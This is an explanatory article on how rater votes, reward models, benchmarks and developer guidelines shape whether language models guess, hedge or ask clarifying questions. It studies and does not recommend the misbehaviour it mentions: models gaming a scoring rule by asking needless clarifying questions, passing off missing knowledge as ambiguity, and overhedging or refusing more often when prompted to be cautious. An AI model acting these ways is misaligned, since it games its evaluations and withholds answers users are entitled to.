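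A clarifying question adds less to the expected score if its answer leaves some ambiguity. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −0.5, and 70% of askers mean women's football, 20% men's cricket, 5% men's rugby and 5% men's basketball. Guessing football at once has an expected score of 0.55. Asking "Which sport do you mean?" raises it to 1, a gain of 0.45. Asking "A men's or a women's tournament?" identifies the askers who mean football, but after "men's" the model still has to guess cricket, which is right two times in three and has an expected score of 0.5. The expected score after this question is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, a gain of 0.30.

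Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used this idea to rank clarifying questions on technical help forums. They score a question q about a post by

Σ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

where the sum runs over possible replies a, P is the chance of each reply, and U measures how complete the post would be with that reply added. In their example, someone needs help setting environment variables on a computer running Ubuntu. Asking which version of Ubuntu they have scores well. Asking the make of the wifi card doesn't, because no reply would help. Nor does asking whether they have one exact version and kernel, because "no" would reveal little.

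Rao and Daumé trained neural networks to estimate both factors from about 77,000 posts, each paired with a question and the author's response. They wanted to rank questions, so their formula leaves out the drawbacks of asking and the value of answering immediately. It therefore can't determine whether to ask even the best question.

Even experts disagree about which clarifying question is best. Rao and Daumé gave pairs of system administrators ten candidate questions for each post. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.15 on the best question and 0.58 on which questions were acceptable. Raters who agree that a model should ask could still disagree about which of two questions is better.

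The value also depends on how the asker will use the answer. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table probably matters more than the food. They trained a model to ask for the missing details that matter most, then tested it with 76 people trying to reproduce reference images. Participants got closer to the images and answered fewer questions.

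### What single-turn judgements reward

Suppose raters comparing replies to the World Cup question take it to be about either football or cricket. Each rater ranks an answer about the sport she has in mind first, a clarifying question second and an answer about the other sport last. If 70% of raters think of football, 70% prefer "Spain won" to "Which sport do you mean?" Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the guess higher than the clarifying question by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

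If askers split the same way, the table gives the opposite ranking, with 0.55 for the guess and 0.80 for the question. In this model, the guess wins the vote whenever p is above 0.5. The question serves askers better whenever p is below 1 − k/(1 + c), which is about 0.87 with the same values of k and c. When p is between 0.5 and about 0.87, the guess therefore wins the vote even though the question serves askers better.

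The conflict arises because a vote doesn't record how much each rater cares. For the same reason, a reply that states its assumption can lose to a silent guess. Football raters, who make up 70%, don't need the words "Assuming you mean women's football", and will prefer the silent guess if they find those words even slightly tedious. Cricket raters may object strongly to the silent guess, but they make up only 30%. The reward gap is again 0.85, even though the extra words lower the reply's value to the majority by only 0.02 and raise its value to the minority by 0.5.

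Training can turn a moderate preference into a near-certainty. If an algorithm maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model, it multiplies the starting odds between two replies by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference between their rewards. With β = 1, a model that began by guessing and asking equally often would end up guessing 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would guess about 4,800 times for every time it asked. Actual training usually stops short of this optimum but moves the model in the same direction.

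Keeping only the majority's choice among several raters widens the gap further. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier preference datasets often do this. With five raters per comparison, each with a 70% chance of preferring the guess, the majority prefers it about 84% of the time, and the gap grows from 0.85 to about 1.64.

Raters can also favour a clarifying question over a guess. If 40% of raters think of football, 30% of cricket and 30% of rugby, the football group prefers "Spain won", but the other 60% prefer the question, so it scores about 0.41 higher. On these assumptions, feedback favours asking only when no reading has a majority.

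### What could change the result

The numbers in both splits are invented for illustration, and the ranking is also an assumption. Its weakest part is probably placing the clarifying question in the middle. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* suggests that raters who see only the next reply may find even an incorrect answer more helpful than a question. In the 40/30/30 case, the question would lose if more than one in six of the cricket and rugby raters preferred the incorrect answer.

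Their view has some logic. Judged on its own, a clarifying question delivers no answer and has a cost of k, so it is worth −k. With the costs in the table, that beats a silent guess only if p is below 0.2. The benefit of asking comes one turn later, which is why Zhang and colleagues assign labels after the asker has replied and the model has answered. They also suspect that raters prefer a complete answer that presumes too much to an incomplete one that asks for clarification. Neither paper tested its explanation by studying raters directly.

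Raters may also miss the other readings of a question. According to Zhang and colleagues, the *AmbigQA* workers found 2.6 times as many answers to ambiguous questions as the original annotations contained. A rater who thinks only of football has no reason to rank a clarifying question second. She sees "Which sport do you mean?" as obtuse and "Australia won" as a factual error. She may also approve of an answer without realizing that the model guessed which sport was meant.

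Raters are also usually not the people who asked the question. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* separates two effects of this difference. Raters may assign different probabilities to the readings than users do, and they may prefer different replies, such as longer and more detailed ones. If nine in ten raters think of football while users are evenly split between football and cricket, the reward model learns a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of "Spain won". For those users, the guess is worth 0.25 and the clarifying question 0.80.

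Written instructions for raters could reverse this result. Suppose some raters follow an instruction to prefer clarifying questions whenever a prompt is unclear, while the rest still split 70/30 against them. A majority will prefer the clarifying question once more than about 29% of raters follow the instruction. To follow it, raters must first notice that the prompt is unclear, which takes effort when one reading comes easily to mind.

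### Tests that reward guessing

Automatic tests can favour guessing even when no person rates the answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state plausible falsehoods partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the best strategy however unsure the model is.

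Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade each answer from 1 to 10, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods.

Developers use scores like these to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive can affect a model even if nobody trains it on the test. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong but still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

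Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the prompt. For a chosen threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, 0.75 means 3 and 0.9 means 9. This is the silent-guess formula again, with the penalty in place of c, and the threshold is where a guess starts to be worth more than a refusal. At c = 0.5, that happens at p = 1/3.

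Different questions call for different penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. If a test states the penalty with each question, it can vary the stakes without making the model infer them.

The argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is about tests, not human raters. The paper cites evidence that RLHF reduces some falsehoods, and a rater who knows the facts can mark a wrong answer below an honest "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that reward models also penalise abstention and reward guessing. That is plausible, but it needs support from measurements of actual reward models.

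### How far the argument applies to unclear questions

Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to a model that asks for clarification. When a test accepts only one answer to an ambiguous question, a model scores best by guessing which reading the test's author intended.

The penalty for errors works less well here because it can reward a model for saying "I don't know" even when it knows the answer to every reading. Suppose a model knows all four winners but gives football only a 70% chance of being the stored reading. With a threshold of 0.75, answering "Spain" earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the model should say "I don't know".

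If the test instead accepts any of the four winners, "Spain" is always marked correct and the penalty never applies, even though "Spain" doesn't answer the cricket fan's question.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges a limit in its definition of an error, which depends only on the prompt and the response. If a person asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones, the definition can't count this as a mistake. The paper suggests adding hidden context to the theory. *I-CALM* (2026) similarly distinguishes factual questions whose answer the model may not know from underspecified ones, where withholding an answer can be the right response.

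Giving a clarifying question 1 − k points could repair the scoring rule. With an error penalty of 0.5 and k = 0.2, asking would then beat guessing when p is below about 0.87, the same threshold as for a real asker. But a model could exploit this rule by asking a needless question whenever it didn't know a fact, earning 0.8 instead of 0. To prevent this, the grader would have to check that the user's question had a real second reading, or wait to see whether the clarifying question led to a correct answer.

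A model can also call a question ambiguous when it actually lacks the knowledge to answer it. Kalai and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT replied that the letters could mean different things depending on context, then wrongly gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. A grader who rewarded every mention of ambiguity would have given this reply some credit.

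One objection to the original argument, reported in InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025), is that people disagree about what counts as a hallucination. This matters for silent guesses because "Spain won" is true of football but misleads the cricket fan.

A more practical objection is that models may not follow a stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions, using a form of the rule that gives credit t for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a model following the rule should never abstain less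 as the threshold rises. Abstention seemed to depend on the prompt's wording and very little on the threshold.

Moon's main results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, although Moon notes that at the two higher thresholds, all four would have scored better by never answering.

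The finding also doesn't refute the incentive argument, because a model that fails to follow a rule in its prompt can still learn from a reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining during reinforcement learning substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

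Moon's questions were about facts, so the result may not hold for ambiguous ones. If it does, a prompt that mentions clarifying questions could make a model ask far more often without making it better at judging when to ask.

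## What developers tell raters and models to do

A developer that wants raters to prefer "Which sport do you mean?" to "Spain won" can say so in the instructions it gives them. OpenAI has published some of its instructions to raters, and both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published long descriptions of how their models should behave. These documents are good evidence of what the developers wanted, but much weaker evidence of what raters did or how models changed.

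### OpenAI's instructions to raters in 2022

An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* contains instructions for the people who judged InstructGPT's answers. OpenAI asked them to consider whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. Four of the points about helpfulness matter for unclear questions:

| Instruction to raters | A reply it seems to favour |
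|---|---|
| Answer the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it wrongly | For "Who was US president in 1693?", an answer about 1963 |
| "Football" shouldn't mean American football, and "the president" needn't be the American one | For "How long is a football field?", an answer that isn't only about the American game |
| If an instruction is too confusing, ask for clarification and explain the confusion | For "what is the", a clarifying question |
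| Don't assume extra context that the user hasn't given | For "Who won the World Cup in 2023?", perhaps an answer that covers several sports |

The first instruction is close to the view that the asker's intention determines the correct answer, but it doesn't require the reply to mention the likely typo. A model can follow it by simply answering about 1963, and someone who really meant 1693 would then get two names from the wrong century with no explanation.

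It can also conflict with OpenAI's advice on truthfulness. OpenAI told raters that a good answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" rejects the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. The question about 1693 also has a false premise. The rater has to decide whether the asker mistyped the year or is wrong about history, which the text alone may not show.

Raters could take the instruction about football to mean either that "football" refers to association football by default or only that they shouldn't assume the American game. The second interpretation fits better with the advice about "the president" and allows an answer that gives both field lengths.

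OpenAI reserved clarifying questions for instructions that were "too confusing". The World Cup question probably isn't confusing enough to qualify, because each of its readings is easy to understand, and a rater who thinks of only one won't be confused. She could follow OpenAI's guidance carefully and still never reward "Which sport do you mean?"

OpenAI illustrated its advice about extra context with writing tasks. If a user wants a polite reply to an email, the model shouldn't invent the excuse that the user is busy this week, but if the user wants an email to Socrates, it can make up whatever it needs. Raters would have had to work out for themselves whether answering "Spain won", which assumes that the asker meant women's football, counts as inventing context.

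For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. Raters following this advice imagine being the asker but still rely on their own idea of what the question means. In a voluntary survey that 19 of the raters answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. When a question didn't name the sport, some of them might well have thought of cricket first and others of football.

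### Differences between training and evaluation

The published instructions, which come from OpenAI's final evaluations, told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. Raters could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was about a high-stakes subject such as medicine.

When producing the training data, raters instead put helpfulness first. For "How much ibuprofen can I give him?", the evaluation instructions give a rater good reason to mark down a reply that could mislead a parent by guessing without saying so, while the training instructions gave her more reason to reward whichever reply seemed most useful. OpenAI also revised the instructions during the project and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the appendix doesn't include all the guidance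 they received.

Raters kept some unclear prompts instead of skipping them. Where they recorded whether a prompt was ambiguous, they marked 7.9% of prompts in the reward model's training set and 5.1% of those used for demonstrations as ambiguous. If the first rate held for all 33,207 prompts in the reward model's set, about 2,600 were ambiguous. The share is far lower than in *AmbigQA*, but the two are hard to compare because nearly half the prompts to OpenAI asked the model to generate text and only about one in eight was an open question. OpenAI's raters also weren't searching Wikipedia for other interpretations.

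### The suspicion about hedging

OpenAI's researchers noticed that InstructGPT sometimes responded that a simple question had no single answer, even when the context made one fairly clear. They called this overhedging, although treating a clear question as ambiguous differs from weakening a claim with "possibly".

OpenAI suspected that its models hedged partly because it had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

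This explanation was a conjecture. The researchers didn't count how often the model behaved this way, and they didn't train a second model on labels from raters who had never received the instruction. The published excerpt doesn't mention epistemic humility, and in its Clinton example, raters are told to mark down a vague answer. The behavior may instead have come from raters liking long answers that covered several possibilities, or from the people who wrote the demonstrations hedging too much.

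An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters, include the advice on humility in only one group's instructions, and train a model on each group's labels. If the advice caused the problem, the model trained on labels from raters who received it should invent ambiguity more often. The InstructGPT researchers called for more study of how instructions affect raters' labels and, in turn, the model's behaviour.

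The researchers had a different guess about why the model sometimes accepted false premises. They thought the training data contained too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn what to do. If so, better instructions alone wouldn't have helped, because raters can't reward a good reply to a kind of question they never see. They believed that collecting prompts on which the model failed, then having raters label the answers, could greatly reduce both problems.

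In its November 2022 launch post for ChatGPT, *Introducing ChatGPT*, OpenAI wrote that the model would ideally ask clarifying questions about ambiguous queries, but that its current models usually guessed what the user intended. The post gave no figures.

The same model can easily claim that a clear question has many answers and then guess without saying so when a question does have several. Rewarding answers that sound humble doesn't necessarily teach a model which questions are ambiguous.

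### Leaving the choice to the rater

Nathan Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), written for a similar task, is much shorter and draws partly on OpenAI's guidelines. It defines the more helpful response as the one the rater personally finds more useful, and omits OpenAI's points about badly asked questions, "football" and clarification.

One fault he lists is claiming to be able to do the task but not doing it. Asking "Which sport do you mean?" is slightly different, but it also leaves the question unanswered, so a rater in a hurry could treat the two alike.

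Lambert tells raters who don't know a subject to do some light research or skip the task. Research might reveal a second reading of the question, but raters are most likely to do it when they feel they don't know the subject. Someone who knows the Harry Potter films well has no obvious reason to check whether the first one had two release dates.

His raters choose a number from 1, for a much better first response, to 8, for a much better second one. There is no midpoint, so a rater who sees a tie has to pick 4 or 5. The scale records how strongly each rater feels, which a simple vote doesn't. Suppose the first response guesses silently and the second states its assumption. If 70% of raters choose 4 and 30% choose 8, the average is 5.2, on the side of the stated assumption, even though most raters slightly preferred the guess. Recording strength helps only if developers use the numbers in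 training instead of reducing them to a winner and a loser.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed asking clarifying questions when necessary and expressing uncertainty as separate default behaviours. One of the Spec's worked examples was the question "how many goalies are typically on the roster?", which doesn't name a sport. OpenAI thought this merited either a clarifying question or an answer covering more than one sport.

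By February 2025, OpenAI had changed the heading. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists the rule as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI advised models to attempt an answer in most cases and state any assumptions, before or while asking for clarification. Exceptions included requests that were particularly unclear or would take substantial resources to answer.

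This roughly matches the earlier calculation of each reply's value. With the invented numbers used there, stating an assumption that the asker could correct was worth more than asking a clarifying question at both levels of confidence. Stating an assumption also suits a rater who sees only one reply, because the reply contains an answer.

The Spec's advice on assumptions and its advice on expressing uncertainty are both guidelines, the lowest of its five levels of authority. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it. For example, asking the mammoth question and requesting a one-word reply is enough to rule out a clarifying question. The rule against lying is one level higher, so a user has to override it explicitly.

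The 27 October version of OpenAI (2025) also separates uncertainty about the question from uncertainty about the facts. It discusses clarifying questions under the risk that a model pursues the wrong goal, such as deleting all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop". It discusses expressing uncertainty under the risk that a model understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine.

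In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI expects a model that acts on a user's behalf to fill in missing details itself, but to take care with actions that are hard to reverse. A user can easily correct an answer about the wrong sport, but may not be able to recover deleted files.

Under the October version, a model should assume that the earlier context still matters, if that is plausible, when it is unclear whether the user is asking a follow-up question or changing the subject. After ten messages about cricket, "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" should therefore get the answer "Australia".

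OpenAI has a similar concern with what the user wants, and asks models to respect both the wording of an instruction and the intention behind it, and normally to ignore an instruction they suspect is a mistake. That could support answering the question about 1693 as if it were about 1963, but it doesn't by itself establish whether the model should mention the change. The question could also be read as resting on a false or unsupported premise. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle such premises.

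Clarifying questions don't suit every product. Developers can build software that sends questions to OpenAI's models and processes the replies automatically. A program that needs the name of a country can't readily use the reply "Which sport do you mean?", and the model's input may not show whether a person will see the reply.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution" of principles for their behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that Anthropic has described these models as trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version of the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 relies more on the model's judgement than on ranked rules.

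In that version, Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider goals and standards that the user hasn't stated. If a user asks who was president in 1693, replying only that nobody was would probably be too literal, while answering about 1963 without mentioning the change could be too liberal. A reply that covers both years avoids both problems.

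Anthropic also wants Claude to be calibrated, meaning its confidence should match the evidence. This guidance mainly covers uncertainty about the facts, not about what a question means.

Anthropic notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time when Claude is working on a long task on its own. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask while continuing to work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. A choice that the user can see and undo serves much the same purpose as a stated assumption. OpenAI's Spec gives similar advice but is more specific about which instructions take priority when they conflict.

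### How the documents can affect training

Developers can influence how a model handles ambiguity most directly through the people who produce its training data. If instructions tell these people to state assumptions, demonstration writers can begin answers with "Assuming you mean women's football", and raters can prefer answers that do this. Developers can also choose raters who already agree with them. When OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters, it compared their rankings with its researchers' and looked for roughly 75% agreement.

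Instructions affect only the comparisons in which raters notice the ambiguity. In the earlier example with a 70/30 split, an instruction to prefer clarifying questions had to determine about 29% of raters' choices to change the result. If raters follow the instruction 80% of the time when they notice a second reading, they have to recognise about 36% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous. If they recognise fewer, the reward model learns to favour guessing despite the instruction.

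Developers can put the same guidance in the prompt of a language model that judges answers, for example "prefer the reply that makes its assumptions clear". This makes it easy to apply a principle to very many answers, but the model can miss a second meaning of a question, as a person can.

Developers can also train a model on the written policies themselves. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI uses with its reasoning models, the model learns to recall the relevant policies and reason about them before it answers. Worked examples could be particularly useful here, because "when appropriate" doesn't specify how unclear a question has to be.

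The published documents don't show how much any of these methods contributed to a particular behaviour. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a statement of the behaviour it wants, written mainly for people, and deliberately leaves out training details. Readers can't tell how many labels, if any, were affected by a line about clarifying questions.

### Whether the models comply

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. The company tries to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, so training may not have caught up. OpenAI adds that training can accidentally teach something that conflicts with the Spec, that it can't cover every situation, and that a model can learn to give the right replies for the wrong reasons.

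If every training example that calls for a clarifying question is very short, a model could learn to ask for clarification whenever a question is short. It would do well on similar examples, but it would also ask for needless clarification of "Who wrote Hamlet?" and guess without saying so when a long question leaves out an important detail.

In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI tried to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples, and it believes the results show real improvement over time. But scores for whole sections of the Spec can't show whether models have become better at noticing ambiguity, because each section covers many other behaviours.

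User requests after release can also conflict with written guidance. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then a ChatGPT model, to produce fewer unnecessary caveats, partly in response to user feedback. The announcement doesn't distinguish needless hedges from useful stated assumptions, though "caveats" could include both.

Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it promoted as needing less back and forth. The model can show its plan at the start, and the user can redirect it while it works. For example, a user who meant a cricket tournament can correct a plan that mentions women's football before reading a long answer about the wrong event.

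## What raters and reward models prefer

Preference datasets record the answers that raters chose, rather than the ones developers' instructions say they should choose. Several research teams have examined these datasets for signs that raters penalize answers that express doubt. Most of this work is about hedges on factual claims, and only a little of it covers prompts that raters could read in more than one way.

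### Hedges in winning and losing answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used lists of phrases to search four preference datasets for expressions of doubt and certainty. For example, "I think it's Nouakchott" is hedged, "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" is emphatic, and "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement.

| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
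|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Each pair has one chosen and one rejected answer, so raters chose about 47% of hedged answers and about 48% of emphatic ones. When the researchers compared the kinds of wording directly, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

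Zhou and colleagues expected raters to favour answers that sounded certain, but adding "I'm certain" to an answer gave it no advantage over a plain statement. The researchers concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty. Their figures also suggest that raters slightly preferred answers with no comment on certainty.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's suspicion that its raters taught InstructGPT to overhedge. But OpenAI told those raters to reward humility, and the people who labelled these four datasets may have had different instructions.

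The differences are small, and a list of phrases doesn't show why an answer contains a hedge. For example, "possibly" in a summary may only repeat the doubt in the original article. One of the datasets also has "synthetic" in its name, which suggests that some of its labels didn't come from people.

The search is also of little use for studying ambiguous questions. "Assuming you mean women's football, Spain won" expresses no doubt that Spain won, so a search for hedges could well count it as a plain statement, the same as "Spain won", which leaves the assumption unstated.

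### A reward model's scores

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on these datasets. They used it to score replies that opened in 30 common ways, answering questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?"

| Wording | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 0.82 |
| Hedged | −1.86 |

The reward scores rank the replies in the same order as the raters' choices, but the gaps between scores are much larger than those choices imply. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Hedged replies won 47% of the time in the datasets, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.1.

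Part of this effect is probably due to how short the test replies were. A rater reading a long answer has much more to judge than one "perhaps", but here the opening phrase was almost the whole reply. Zhou and colleagues describe the replies as expressions like "I think it's", so the reward model may even have scored replies that never named a capital. The scores are good evidence that this model penalised hedges, but we can't reliably infer from them how strongly raters dislike hedging.

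The order of the scores may help explain why models trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges when Zhou and colleagues prompted them to express how certain they were. Versions without RLHF did the reverse. The researchers compared three OpenAI models: davinci, which had only pretraining; text-davinci-002, which also had supervised fine-tuning; and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. They also compared Llama 2 models before and after fine-tuning and RLHF.

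RLHF could encourage emphatic phrases even though raters don't favour them. A prompt that asks for an expression of certainty discourages plain statements, which leaves emphatic and doubtful replies, and the reward model scored the emphatic ones higher. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers from nine widely used models contained any expression of doubt or certainty, as one would expect if plain statements score best.

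This explanation is tentative because OpenAI and Meta used their own reward models, not the one that Zhou and colleagues tested. The Llama comparison also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

### What people do with a hedged answer

A rater can dislike a hedge that would help someone acting on the answer. Zhou and colleagues studied this with a trivia game about little-known capitals. They showed 25 people in the United States the openings of replies from an imaginary assistant and asked whether they would rely on each reply or look up the answer later. On average, participants relied on 89% of emphatic replies, 86% of plain ones and just under 10% of hedged ones.

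People treated a plain statement almost exactly like a claim of certainty. So if a model silently guesses which sport a question is about and answers "Spain won", a cricket fan has little reason to check. "I think it was Spain" would probably make her look it up, and she might then discover the mix-up, even without any mention of other sports.

In three further versions of the game, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking up the answer.

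When Marvin hedged only wrong answers and was emphatic only about correct ones, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. This figure is probably higher because the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove careless ones. Even so, people could clearly learn to use hedges.

In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers emphatically during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, even though Marvin made no more such mistakes. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers, participants' accuracy was lower at first, at 66%, but later rose to 98%, so false confidence had the longer-lasting effect.

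A rater who sees only one reply to each question can't observe either effect. However, hedges were unusually useful in the game because half of Marvin's answers were wrong, and they would be less useful from a model that was nearly always right.

### Confidence scores on identical answers

Hedged and plain answers in a preference dataset can differ in many ways besides the hedge. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed those differences by comparing copies of the same answer. They took answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other, in a line such as "Confidence: 9". The prompt explained the scale.

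A standard reward model and a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as reward scores, both consistently scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher confidence number. This held for both the better and the worse answer in each RewardBench pair. When the better answer had a low number and the worse one a high number, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

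The reward models favored confidence in poor answers as well as good ones. Rewarding it in good answers makes sense, because a correct answer with a confidence score of 9 is more useful than the same answer with a 2. But giving a poor answer a low score would be more honest.

Raters probably didn't teach the models this preference directly, since few preference datasets contain confidence scores. The models may have generalised from confident wording, or simply learned that higher numbers tend to accompany better things. Leng and colleagues corrected much of it with additional training, in which the reward model R had to make this sum as large as possible:

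log σ(R(good, high) − R(good, low)) + log σ(R(bad, low) − R(bad, high))

Here σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The first term rewards high confidence in a good answer, and the second rewards low confidence in a bad one. After this training, the reward model tended to score a bad answer higher when it came with a low confidence number, and it ranked answers without confidence numbers about as well as before.

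These results are about uncertainty over facts, and a single confidence score works poorly for ambiguous questions. A model might be 99% sure that Spain won the women's football World Cup but only 70% sure that the asker meant football. If it answered "Spain won. Confidence: 7", the asker couldn't tell whether it doubted the result or its reading of the question.

### Whether hedged answers deserve to lose

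Hedged answers may lose comparisons simply because they are more often wrong. If a model's hedging tracks its accuracy at least loosely, it will hedge more often when it is wrong. A rater who checks the facts would then reject more hedged answers, even if she had no objection to "I think".

When Zhou and colleagues had nine models express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The team's count of hedges in preference data didn't account for correctness, so a difference in accuracy could explain why hedged answers won slightly less often.

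Hedged answers can also contain less information. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told five models to write cautiously, assertively or in other styles. Raters saw the answers but not these instructions. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model told to be cautious wrote that it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could reasonably mark this answer down without disliking caution.

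The models also refused in 24% of cases when they wrote cautiously, compared with 3.5% under ordinary instructions. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison, but they still judged 14.6% of the remaining cautious answers irrelevant, compared with 10.2% of ordinary answers and 5.3% of assertive ones.

Factual errors showed a different pattern:

| Style | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
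|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters thought the cautious answers were the least accurate, but the researchers found them the most accurate, possibly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Raters missed many errors in every style, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They missed the most in assertive answers, marking about one error for every eleven the researchers found.

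The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error, across five styles, so each figure in the right-hand column comes from roughly 50 or 60 answers. Some of the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. In the raters' column, which comes from a larger sample, people who looked for mistakes saw fewer of them in assertive writing.

Differences in quality could explain why hedged answers did slightly worse in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched. They can't explain why reward models gave different scores to identical answers, or why raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment saw more errors in the answers that apparently contained fewer. To measure raters' dislike of hedges by itself, researchers would have to show them the same answer with and without "I think".

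A similar test would be useful for ambiguous questions. Researchers could compare "Spain won" with "Assuming you mean women's football, Spain won", which differ only in the stated assumption.

### Prompts that raters read differently

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of answers on which raters disagreed, sometimes because the prompt was unclear. It used two datasets built mainly from real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five, although its standard release leaves out pairs with high disagreement. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where every preference was slight or a tie.

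The researchers then examined samples of these disagreements to find their causes, and a disagreement could have more than one. They judged that an underspecified prompt contributed to 20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%.

One of the underspecified prompts was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One reply described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed the server's command prompt and waited for input. Raters had good reason to choose differently, depending on whether they wanted a description or a simulation.

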